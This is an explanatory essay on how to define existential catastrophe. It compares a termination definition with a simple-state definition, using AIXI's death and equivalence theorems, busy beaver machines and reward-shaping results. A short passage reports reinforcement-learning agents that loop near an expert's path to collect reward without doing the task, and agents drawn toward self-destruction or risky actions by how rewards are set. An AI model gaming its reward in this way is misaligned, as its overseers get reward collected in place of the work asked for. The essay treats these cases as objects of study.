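# How to define existential catastrophe: the end of computation or a future of simple states

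## The two definitions and the assumptions that join them

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's long-term future or destroys most of its value. Philosophers and scientists who study threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI use the term for the worst outcomes they consider, but they have never fully agreed on how to define it. Two computers illustrate one of the choices involved. Suppose someone switches off the first, while the second stays on and prints zeros forever. Neither does useful work any more, so anyone who wanted that from them might call both dead. But the second is still running, and a full record of its activity would never end.

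Under the *termination definition*, an existential catastrophe is an event after which there are no more observers and no more complex computation. Under the *simple-state definition*, it is arrival at a state after which the world continues but produces only simple, uninteresting states. Either could happen to a world. Neither name is standard. The parts of the comparison come from philosophy, probability theory and computer science, but nobody appears to have compared these two definitions before.

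Termination is the looser idea, because people mean very different things by the end of everything. The most extreme version is a *strict halt*, in which nothing happens afterwards, not even the cooling of a rock. A much less extreme version is the disappearance of observers, which could happen while stars went on burning. An observer can be a system that has experiences or one that gathers and uses information. A thermostat is presumably an observer only in the second sense. Complex computation, meaning information processing that is neither repetitive nor noise, could also stop while plenty of simple activity continued.

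A strict halt would end both observers and complex computation, since nothing can observe or compute in a world where nothing happens. But both could also end without a halt. The termination definition requires only the loss of both, so the computer that prints zeros, if treated as a whole world, satisfies it while still running. The terms alone don't settle whether observers could vanish while complex computation continued, or the other way round.

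### The definitions in use

The simplest existing definition equates existential catastrophe with extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define it as an event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like its crispness but find it too narrow, because an inescapable tyranny would ruin the future while leaving people alive.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so the term covered more than extinction from the start. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) gave the definition that most people now quote, in which the threat is either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic loss, never made good, of its potential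 for "desirable future development". *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) still starts from that wording. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) shortened it to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which doesn't need to mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

Bostrom's sentence defines existential risk, whereas an existential catastrophe is the event itself. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that writers often blur the two. The same post discusses how much potential must be lost for an event to count as a catastrophe. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but he requires that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain.

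Bostrom's word "premature" is more important than it seems. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. If people lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision. Bostrom even calls such endings "existential successes", provided humanity had first realised a good part of its potential. Neither the termination definition nor the simple-state definition includes a word like "premature". Taken literally, both count the final running down of the universe as a catastrophe, even after trillions of good years. Adding the word would require explaining when an ending comes too early. Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control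 over nature close to the highest feasible.

The two definitions compared here also differ in scope from Bostrom's and Ord's, which concern humanity and any successors it may have. These two are about a world. If every human died tomorrow and chimpanzees survived, there would still be observers, so neither definition would apply. They also wouldn't apply if a distant alien civilisation survived, which looks wrong. Greaves argues that the extinction of life from Earth should count as an existential catastrophe even if unrelated aliens exist. Anyone using either definition therefore has to say first whether it covers the whole universe or only the part that humanity and its descendants could have filled.

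### Leaving values out

Both definitions are meant to describe the event without saying what is valuable, which is unusual in this field. Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes and regards two of them as purely descriptive: human extinction, and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. The other two depend on a judgement of value. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches technological maturity but makes dismal use of the technology. In a subsequent ruination, it starts well but later loses its prospects. Greaves applies a stricter test, under which a descriptive definition may contain no evaluative concept, and finds that among existing definitions of existential catastrophe, only those based on premature extinction pass.

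One reason to want such a definition is that people who disagree about what "potential" is could still agree on whether the universe has halted. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, contrasts the transhumanist, who hopes that technology will carry people beyond their present biology, with the anarcho-primitivist, who might hold that life reaches its full potential once people return to hunting and gathering. No fact about the world decides between them. *Democratising Risk* makes a more political form of the complaint against an influential approach on which a maximally technological future could have enormous utilitarian value, so that failing to realise this value is itself an existential catastrophe. The future hoped for by people who never shared this vision then counts as a catastrophe.

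Greaves is not persuaded that a purely descriptive definition gains much. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her in correspondence that it might have advantages, and one she considers is that some scientific settings discourage talk of values. She replies that it only moves the disagreement, because people with different values would agree on which events are existential catastrophes but still disagree about how bad those events are. That seems right, and Bostrom accepts something like it for extinction. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe but allows that some might be fairly benign on some theories of value. Still, a descriptive definition is useful because it makes it easier to see whether two people disagree about what would happen or about how much it would matter.

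A more immediate problem with the simple-state definition is that it uses the word "uninteresting" without specifying to whom. Until someone replaces the word with a measure, the definition depends on a value judgement.

### Measuring simplicity

The obvious candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, add that the program has to stop once it has printed the string. In symbols, if *U* is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, then *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program *p* for which *U*(*p*) = *x*. Take these two strings of twenty digits:

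- 01010101010101010101
- 11010001101110010100

A program for the repetitive string can be "print 01 ten times". For the irregular string, which stands in for twenty coin tosses, the shortest program is probably "print" followed by all twenty digits. The saving is small for strings this short, but it grows with their length. For 10,000 alternating digits, only the number in the instruction changes, and the number 10,000 takes 14 binary digits to write down. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly be about 10,000 bits long.

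The "almost certainly" follows from counting programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than that, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The output of the computer that prints zeros is one of these rare exceptions, and is about as regular as a string can be. A program that prints a million zeros has to contain only a fixed instruction and a count of about 20 bits.

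Changing the programming language shifts every value of *K* by up to a fixed amount, so *K* means little unless the string is long. No program can compute *K* for every string, although *Measuring complexity* (2019) notes that one can often approximate it in practice. A more serious problem for a definition of catastrophe is that *K* measures randomness. Only perfectly random strings resist all compression. An ordinary compression program will shrink a novel to less than half its size but cannot shrink static, so by this measure a universe of static is more complex than a universe of novels. Low Kolmogorov complexity would identify the world of zeros but not the world of noise, which most people would find just as dead. This is why the definition of complex computation above excludes noise as well as repetition, and why *K* alone is not enough to judge a noisy world.

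### From one definition to the other

The two definitions look like one because a world that produces only simple states from some point on also seems to meet the definition of termination. After that point, no complex computation is going on in the world, because complex computation would show up in its states. ("State" has to include inner workings here, since a machine could do long and varied sums and print a zero after each one.) If observers need complexity, there are no observers either.

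Suppose instead that all observers are gone. If complex computation always comes with observers, then it has ended too, and whatever still happens is repetition or noise. If noise counts as simple, this is the future that the simple-state definition describes.

A strict halt breaks the symmetry between the two definitions. The simple-state definition requires the world to continue, so on a literal reading a computer that someone switched off never satisfies it. One can avoid this by repeating the last state for every later moment, as one might treat a stopped film as an endless still. Or one can argue that the difference doesn't matter, because an endless run of zeros and the absence of any further states are both worth nothing. In the first case below, a formal model of an agent whose world stops responding, an equivalence of this sort can even be a theorem.

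The reasoning so far leans on four assumptions:

1. Observers need complexity.
2. Complexity brings observers.
3. Whatever follows the event is worth nothing.
4. The world never leaves the state it has reached.

These assumptions are plausible but not obviously true. Each of the eight cases in the coming sections tests one or more of them.

The assumption that observers need complexity is probably the one most people would readily accept. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a mathematical treatment of what it takes for anything to last, assumes a version of it without proving it. In that version, a subject must compute to predict its surroundings, and must predict them to survive. This premise covers things that have to cope with a changing environment, but a thermostat also gathers and uses information, and it is not complex. If observers are beings with experiences, whether they need complexity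 depends on what experience requires, and some theories of consciousness attribute a little experience to very simple systems.

Whether complexity brings observers depends almost entirely on which sense of "observer" is meant. Anything that carries out complex information processing uses information, so the claim is close to a truism if using information is enough to make something an observer. Whether complexity also brings experience is an open question. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological intelligence. Such a civilisation might be very wealthy and capable and yet, as he puts it, "uninhabited". It would carry out a great deal of complex computation, possibly with no one to experience any of it.

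The assumption that whatever follows is worth nothing differs from the others because it is about value. Using it to join the two definitions brings back the judgement that both were meant to avoid. It resembles a view that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, on which nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good. They argue against Dichotomy, partly because different groups may divide up the resources of the future and use them in different ways. That is a good argument about rich and varied futures, but a universe of zeros would still be close to worthless.

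The more serious worry is that a simple future could be worth less than nothing. A forum post on the conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation models three kinds of world: one in which humanity is extinct, one with suffering on an astronomical scale, and one with neither. The post assumes that the suffering world is much further below extinction in value than the ordinary world is above it. Suppose the future were one short moment of pain repeated forever. A fairly short program could describe it, yet nearly everyone would prefer a strict halt. If such a future is possible, halting and repeating are not equally bad, so we can't get from one definition to the other by assuming that they are.

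### States that nothing leaves

The remaining assumption is permanence, which requires what probability theory calls an *absorbing state*, a state that a system can enter but never leave. The term is usually applied to Markov chains, models in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. A state is absorbing if the probability of staying in it is exactly 1, as with the last square in snakes and ladders. The forum model treats extinction as an absorbing state. *Survival Strategies* treats non-survival the same way for anything that can survive, whether a species, a machine or a civilisation. It defines survival as staying in some given state, and its only other condition is that non-survival is permanent.

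The simple-state definition stretches the term a little. A world that forever alternates between two states keeps leaving each of them, but it never leaves the pair. So the definition requires a set of simple states that the world cannot leave once it has entered.

A simple state isn't necessarily permanent. The early universe was a hot and nearly uniform gas, which is easy to describe in outline, and it went on to produce stars and intelligent life. A state that is very hard to leave isn't necessarily permanent either. If a ruined civilisation has one chance in a thousand of recovering in any given century, it will stay ruined for 100,000 years on average, which is far longer than recorded history. But the chance that it is still ruined after a million years is only about 1 in 22,000, so on the time scales that matter to Bostrom and Ord, its ruin is a delay.

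Torres thinks the demand for permanence is too strong for a related reason. It would exclude a collapse that lasts for billions of years and then ends, even though such a collapse is permanent for every practical purpose. Greaves raises the more radical objection that even human extinction is not absorbing if one insists on a probability of exactly 1, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom, though this is extremely unlikely.

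If she is right, there may be no strictly absorbing state in the physical world, and the fourth assumption has to become the claim that the chance of leaving is too small to matter. The same thought leads Greaves towards definitions based on expected value, the average of the values of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Those definitions belong with the case of a permanent dictatorship. In a mathematical model, we can simply set the probability of staying in a state to 1, and a model with a single agent is enough to show what follows.

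## An agent whose world stops responding

An agent that can only act and observe could come to an end in two ways. After some action, it might never receive anything again, or it might receive the same signal forever, whatever it did. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an agent which maximises reward should treat these two endings alike, as long as the repeated signal carries a reward of zero. The paper is about the death of one artificial agent and doesn't discuss the end of a world, but its theorem is probably the closest thing there is to a proof that halting and repeating are the same catastrophe.

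### AIXI and its missing probability

The agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. At each step the agent chooses an action and its environment returns a *percept*, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn left and receive a camera image and a reward of 1 for picking up dust. The *history* is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action. Mathematically, the agent is just its policy.

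AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, starts with more confidence in the simpler ones, and revises its confidence by Bayes' rule as percepts come in. An environment of Kolmogorov complexity *K* gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight. AIXI then takes the action that leads to the most reward on average over all these hypotheses. No computer could run AIXI, but it serves as an upper limit because no other agent does better on that average.

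An endless sum of rewards could be infinite, so each step is given a weight, or discount, and the weights have a finite total. In the examples below, step *t* has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so the first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. The *value* of a policy is its expected weighted sum of rewards.

The probabilities of everything that could happen next normally add up to 1, but AIXI's may not. Each of its hypotheses is a program that prints percepts, and some programs stop printing, either because they halt or because they get stuck in a loop that produces no output. AIXI can't exclude all these programs in advance because no algorithm can find them all, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt.

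Suppose that an agent can receive only two percepts, a bright image and a dark one, and that a hypothesis gives the bright image a probability of 0.6 and the dark one 0.3. Such a hypothesis is a *semimeasure*, which is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1. The shortfall, here 0.1, is the *semimeasure loss*.

### Two definitions of death

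Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* the action that the agent has just taken, and write *μ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) for the probability that the environment *μ* responds with the percept *e*. Then the chance of death at this step is

*L*(*h*, *a*) = 1 − Σ *μ*(*e* | *h*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts. In the example it is 1 − (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.1. The word "death" is fairly literal here. A policy only accepts histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives the policy has nothing to work on, and the agent never acts again. The definition is also very flexible. Whatever sequence of death probabilities one writes down, some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

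Their other definition uses an absorbing state. The agent is in a *death-state* if the environment returns one particular percept, the death percept, with probability 1 at this and every later step, no matter what the agent does. The observation in that percept could be a black screen or a picture of a duck without making any difference, because the agent can't do anything about it. But the reward matters, because an agent that expects −5 at every step after death will do much more to stay alive than one that expects 0.

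These two deaths look a lot like the two definitions of existential catastrophe, although Martin and colleagues don't make that comparison. Missing probability is a halt, at least from the agent's perspective. The death-state is about as simple as a state can be, and the agent never leaves it.

### The equivalence theorem

To connect the two, Martin and colleagues take any environment *μ* with missing probability and build a matching environment *μ*′ that has a death-state in its place. The construction has five parts:

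1. Add one new percept, the death percept, which *μ* never produces.
2. Set its reward to exactly 0.
3. Leave the probability of every ordinary percept as it was in *μ*.
4. Give the death percept all the probability that was missing.
5. Once it has appeared, let it appear with probability 1 at every later step.

In the example, the bright image still has probability 0.6, the dark one still has 0.3, and the death percept gets the remaining 0.1. The probabilities now add up to 1, so in *μ*′ the exchange never stops. Assigning the leftover probability to an extra symbol is a general technique, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses it too.

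The theorem is that every policy has the same value in *μ* as in *μ*′. The proof is short:

- Write out the value of the policy in *μ*′. For each future step *k*, it contains one term for every sequence of percepts that could lead up to *k*. The term is the weight of step *k*, times the reward at step *k*, times the probability of the sequence.
- Separate the sequences that contain the death percept from those that don't. Since the death percept never goes away once it has appeared, any sequence that contains it also ends with it.
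- A sequence without the death percept has the same probability in *μ*′ as in *μ*, by part 3 of the construction. Its reward and its weight are the same as well. So these terms add up to exactly the value of the policy in *μ*.
- In a sequence that ends with the death percept, the reward at step *k* is 0. So each of these terms is 0, and there is nothing left to add.

An agent that maximises value will behave identically in two environments if each policy has the same value in both. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent with missing probability in its model of the world therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though no one specified that reward.

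The last step of the proof depends on the death percept having a reward of zero. If it had some other reward *d*, the terms for the dead sequences would add up to *d* times the total weight of the steps that the agent can expect to spend dead. That sum would be zero only if the agent never died.

The proof does not depend on the repetition, however. If the environment instead showed the agent an endless, varied film after death, with a reward of 0 at every step and no way back, the dead sequences would still contribute nothing and the proof would still hold. So the theorem equates a halt with any permanent continuation that is worth nothing, whether or not it is simple. This supports the simple-state definition much less than one might have hoped. Of the four assumptions that join the two definitions of catastrophe, the theorem needs permanence, which the construction stipulates, and worthlessness.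 It does not use the two about observers and complexity.

The theorem also depends on how rewards are added up. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found a flaw in the older formula for AIXI's value, which counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. In their example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. The older formula gives the first action a value of 0, because no history that starts with it lasts forever, so the agent chooses the tiny reward. If the environment instead entered a death-state with reward 0, the history would be infinite and the agent would choose the reward of 1. The older formula therefore ignores any reward received before a halt. Applied to a civilisation, it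 would give no value to the centuries before an extinction. Martin and colleagues' theorem needs the newer formula, which counts every reward the agent receives.

### Moving the zero

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment that makes the role of the zero easier to see. The agent has two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives.

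An agent that always chooses action 1 gets a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1.

An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its reward at step *t* only if it has survived *t* coin tosses, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ. That probability multiplies the weight of the step, which is also 2⁻ᵗ, so the value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The agent prefers the safe action, action 1. If we subtract 2 from every reward, action 1 gives −1 and action 2 gives 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this wouldn't change which action the agent prefers, just as converting from Celsius to kelvin doesn't change which of two days is warmer. But here, always choosing action 1 is now worth −1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 0 because the agent gets zero reward both while it lives and afterwards, so the agent now prefers action 2.

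The flip occurs because the subtraction applies only to the steps the agent lives to see. The safe agent sees all of them, with a total weight of 1, so it loses 2. The agent that gambles can expect to see steps with a total weight of only 1/3, so it loses 2/3.

The remedy is to put a death-state in place of the halt and subtract 2 from its reward as well. Always choosing action 2 still pays 0 while the agent lives, but now it pays −2 at every step after death. The probability of being dead by step *t* is 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, so the value is

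−2 × [(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …)] = −2 × (1 − 1/3) = −4/3.

The safe action is worth −1 and wins again, by the same margin of 1/3 as at the start.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | What follows death | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a halt, or 0 forever | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1 and 0 | a halt, or 0 forever | −1 | 0 |
| −1 and 0 | −2 forever | −1 | −4/3 |

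Any subtraction above 1/2 is enough to cause the flip; it doesn't have to be as large as 2. With rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the dangerous one about 0.47, even though every reward is still positive and the agent would lose something by dying.

So a halt is equal to a persisting state only if that state is worth zero. In a world with only one kind of ending, a state that repeats forever with a constant reward can always be made to meet this condition by subtracting that reward from every reward. The agent's preferences stay the same, the repeating state is now worth 0, and the theorem applies. This doesn't work in a world that could either halt or enter a state that gives a reward of −1 forever. If the halt is worth zero, the other ending is worse than halting, and no relabelling will make the two equal. The possibility of an ending worse than halting matters most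 for a permanent dictatorship.

The same zero has caused trouble in practice. Reinforcement learning systems usually practise a task in separate attempts, or episodes, and the standard notation treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state with reward 0. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied algorithms that imitate an expert and infer the rewards from the expert's behaviour. Some of these algorithms can produce only positive rewards, which gives the agent a reason never to finish, so it may loop near the expert's path, collecting reward without doing the task. Others produce only negative rewards, which can teach the agent to end the episode as soon as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning a reward for the absorbing state too.

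*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, turned this into a pair of tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state and end the episode. The tasks differ only in their rewards, which are all +1 in one and all −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when the rewards are negative and badly when they are positive. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same hazard in a technique that speeds up learning with additional rewards. Adding a constant to every reward except those for entering a final state can make the agent seek any ending, however poor, or avoid all of them.

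### Seeking death and believing in survival

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an idealised agent that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death as long as another action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Both proofs rely on certain death being worth 0, which is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

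They tentatively suggest using this for AI safety. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way, which might stop it from improving itself to the point where it threatened people. They admit that an agent bent on its own destruction would also be dangerous. The theorems cover only certain death, so an agent with only positive rewards may still accept a large risk of dying, as in the example with rewards of 0.4 and 1.4.

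AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of death from experience, and its estimate is predictably too low. Suppose it starts out equally confident in two hypotheses, the perilous environment and a safe copy in which action 2 always gives a reward of 2. If it chooses action 2 ten times and still receives percepts, that outcome had a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the perilous hypothesis and was certain under the safe one. AIXI now favours the safe hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. Only its death would have been evidence for the perilous hypothesis, and it can't learn from that.

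Martin and colleagues show that this happens quite generally. As long as AIXI survives, its confidence in a risky environment never grows relative to its confidence in the safe version of that environment. The greater the danger it has survived, the safer it believes it is. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it actually takes goes to zero, even if the true chance does not.

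One exception is an environment with a cliff, where walking along the top is harmless and jumping is always fatal. AIXI never jumps, so it never survives a risk and has no evidence to distinguish this environment from one where jumping is safe. It becomes sure that it will live forever but doesn't conclude that it is immortal, because it still believes that a jump might kill it.

If the endings were death-states, none of this would change before death, because the ordinary percepts have the same probabilities in *μ* and *μ*′. After death, an agent that received the death percept could work out that its environment had been risky all along. It couldn't do anything with this knowledge, so its value would be the same as if it had halted. But unlike a halt, which leaves no observer, the death-state formally leaves an agent that still receives percepts and acts. If an observer only has to gather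 information, it is doubtful whether the death-state satisfies the termination definition, even though by the theorem it is exactly as bad as a halt.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Nine years after the paper on death, Hutter co-authored an objection to it. Wyeth and Hutter argue that missing probability can just as naturally be read as ignorance. A hypothesis that stops printing percepts may have run out of predictions, much as a five-day weather forecast makes no prediction for the sixth day. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. Wyeth repeats the point in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about their paper, where he calls the death interpretation insufficiently justified.

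On their reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, all those that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. With 0.6 for the bright image and 0.3 for the dark one, the true probability of the bright image could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. To get a single value from this set, they use the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. In this setting it equals the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives. This amounts to giving the missing probability to the worst thing that could come next.

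If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst that could come next is 0 forever. The Choquet integral then gives the same values as the death interpretation, which helps explain why people could use the formula for years without choosing between the two readings. But in the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is 1 forever. An agent that always chooses action 2 gets 2 for as long as the predictions last and at least 1 after that, so its value is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. Always choosing action 1 is still worth 1. Action 2, the dangerous action, is therefore now the better choice, although it was the worse one when missing probability meant death.

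The Choquet integral also removes the flip. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the value of the worst continuation by 2 as well. The two policies are then worth −1 and −2/3, so their ranking stays the same. The death interpretation can produce a flip only because it keeps the value of an ending at 0 while the other rewards change.

Another option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, is to share out the missing probability among the percepts that the hypotheses do predict. This removes the danger completely in the perilous environment. Always choosing action 2 there is worth 2/3 if the missing probability is treated as death, 4/3 if it is treated as the worst case, and 2 if it is shared out.

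Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled which reading is right. They concede that ignorance is not by itself a reason for pessimism, and they think a better-justified version of Solomonoff's approach might be the answer. They also show that someone who keeps the death interpretation doesn't have to use a value of 0, because they can assign a utility, whether very low or quite high, directly to each history that ends. Using the sum of rewards received so far is customary but not required.

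The objection seems strong against AIXI's beliefs, where probability is missing because some programs fail to print anything, which can happen for many reasons unrelated to danger. It is weaker when the missing probability is in the true environment. If we stipulate that the percepts really do stop, "death" is a reasonable word for it. The equivalence theorem holds in both cases because it applies to any environment with missing probability, however we interpret the gap.

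### From one agent to a civilisation

AIXI is not part of the world it models. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI considers only computable environments and, because it is not computable itself, cannot represent itself as part of any of them. Its model therefore contains no body that could die and no bystanders who could survive, so everything the model describes ends when the percepts stop. Other people carry on after a person's percepts stop. A civilisation is also part of its world, and its end is an event in that world, with ruins and possibly survivors. Halting in the sense of Martin and colleagues is therefore very different from a strict halt of the universe.

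Destruction is hard to define even for a single agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, suggest it could mean either that all future rewards are 0 or that future percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. They deliberately don't commit to either definition, partly because an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine. The original would then receive no reward and no observations, but on some views of personal identity the agent would still be alive. The same problem arises on a larger scale for a civilisation with settlements in several places. The second definition also doesn't require the world to become simple or worthless, since an agent that watched an excellent film forever, unable to influence it, would count as destroyed.

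AIXI also has a single stream of rewards, and whoever sets up the problem decides which reward level counts as zero. A civilisation has billions of members who disagree about what is worth having, and there is no agreed level at which its continued existence would be no better or worse than extinction. The result depends on that level, so people who set it differently can disagree about whether a given stagnant future is better or worse than extinction.

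With a discount weight of 2⁻ᵗ, everything after the twentieth step counts for less than a millionth of the total, so it hardly matters whether a repeating state that begins that late is worth 0 or slightly less. But much of the concern about existential catastrophe comes from people who think the distant future matters about as much as the present. Without any discount, a state worth even slightly less than 0 at each step would, if it lasted forever, eventually outweigh all the good that came before it, whereas a halt would not.

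Finally, the death-state is simple only in what the agent observes. The world could be thriving but no longer sending signals, and the agent itself could be computing the digits of pi. The theorem rules out neither, because it covers only rewards. In a small world that a program computes in full, with no agent outside it, no such activity can be hidden, and we can also ask how long a program must be to produce each kind of ending.

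## Programs that halt and programs that repeat

Turing machines are among the smallest worlds in which both endings have exact definitions. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that stands on one square at a time. It also has a few internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Aaronson (2020), in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, works through a machine with two states, which starts in state A on a tape of zeros:

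| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

After five steps the tape holds four 1s in a row, and the machine is in state B with its head on the second of them. The entry for that situation is "halt", so the sixth step is the last. This is a strict halt, at least for the world on the tape.

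Suppose we change only that entry. If it becomes "write 1, move right, go to A", the head steps onto the third 1, the table sends it back to the second, and it moves between those two squares forever. If it becomes "write 1, move left, go to A", the head keeps moving left overall, adding two more 1s every four steps and then repeating the same pattern two squares further left. All three machines have the same first five steps, so nobody watching the tape could tell them apart during those steps.

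A machine's *configuration* at a given moment is its state, the position of its head and everything on the tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) calls a machine a *cycler* if it returns to an earlier configuration and so repeats itself forever. A *translated cycler* repeats the same pattern further along the tape each time.

Repetition is a rough test of whether a future is simple. A machine that counts upwards in binary forever never repeats a configuration, so the test doesn't class its future as simple, although hardly anyone would find that future interesting. The test may also be wrong to class a very long loop as simple if a great deal happens on each lap. Kolmogorov complexity is a worse test here because the machine's table and the number *t* are enough to reconstruct the tape at step *t*, so even the most intricate tape that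 a small machine ever produces has a short description.

### Sorting 181 million machines

The *n*th busy beaver number, BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states can take before halting when started on a tape of zeros. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this was the record, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever.

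An online collaboration, made up mostly of people without academic posts, finished the job in 2024. The program Coq, which checks proofs step by step, verified the whole argument. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables, but most differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never reaches. That left 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 don't. (These figures don't give the odds of halting for a typical world, because the list leaves out machines whose tables have no way to halt.)

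The halting machines were easy to settle. More than 99.99% of them stop within 4,100 steps, and the collaboration ran the other 183 until they stopped. For the machines that don't halt, it wrote *deciders*, programs that analyze a machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". No decider can settle every machine, because Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine for every program whether it will halt.

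The decider that settled the most machines looks for loops. It runs a machine for a while, records the state and symbol at each step, and searches for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. If the head is on the same square at the start of both occurrences, the machine is a cycler. If the head is instead at the furthest point it has yet reached, on the same side both times, only untouched zeros lie ahead. The same steps must then repeat further along the tape, so the machine is a translated cycler. This method settled 95.48% of the machines that never halt. About 86% of those were translated cyclers and 14% were cyclers, so most of them repeat their steps without ever returning to an earlier configuration.

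For nearly all the remaining machines, the deciders showed that the machine never halts by finding a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and can't be left. The simple-state definition also relies on a set that a world can't leave, but the configurations in the deciders' sets don't have to be simple. A proof that a world will never halt therefore need not show whether it will ever become dull.

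Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, then settles into a drifting pattern that repeats with a period of over 8 billion steps. At a billion steps per second, the machine would take about 10³⁵ years to start repeating. This world is lively for almost any purpose, but under the simple-state definition it is certain to end in catastrophe.

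### Six states

Researchers have not finished sorting the six-state machines, and they may never finish. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the lower bound for BB(6) established in 2022 had more digits than the universe has atoms, and the record has grown since. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the collaboration's own page, 608 machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. All of them had run for at least 10¹³ steps. Work on machines with two states and five symbols is further along. BusyBeaverWiki listed only 37 of these as undecided in early November, after the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) had confirmed 22 proofs that contributors produced with AI systems.

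The best-known undecided machine is Antihydra. It effectively tracks a number that starts at 8 and a counter that starts at 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if the number is odd, then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if the counter ever falls below 0.

If odd and even numbers came up like coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per round on average. Let *p* be the chance that it ever falls one point below its present level. Either it falls at once, or it first rises by two and then has to fall by three, so

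*p* = 1/2 + 1/2 × *p*³,

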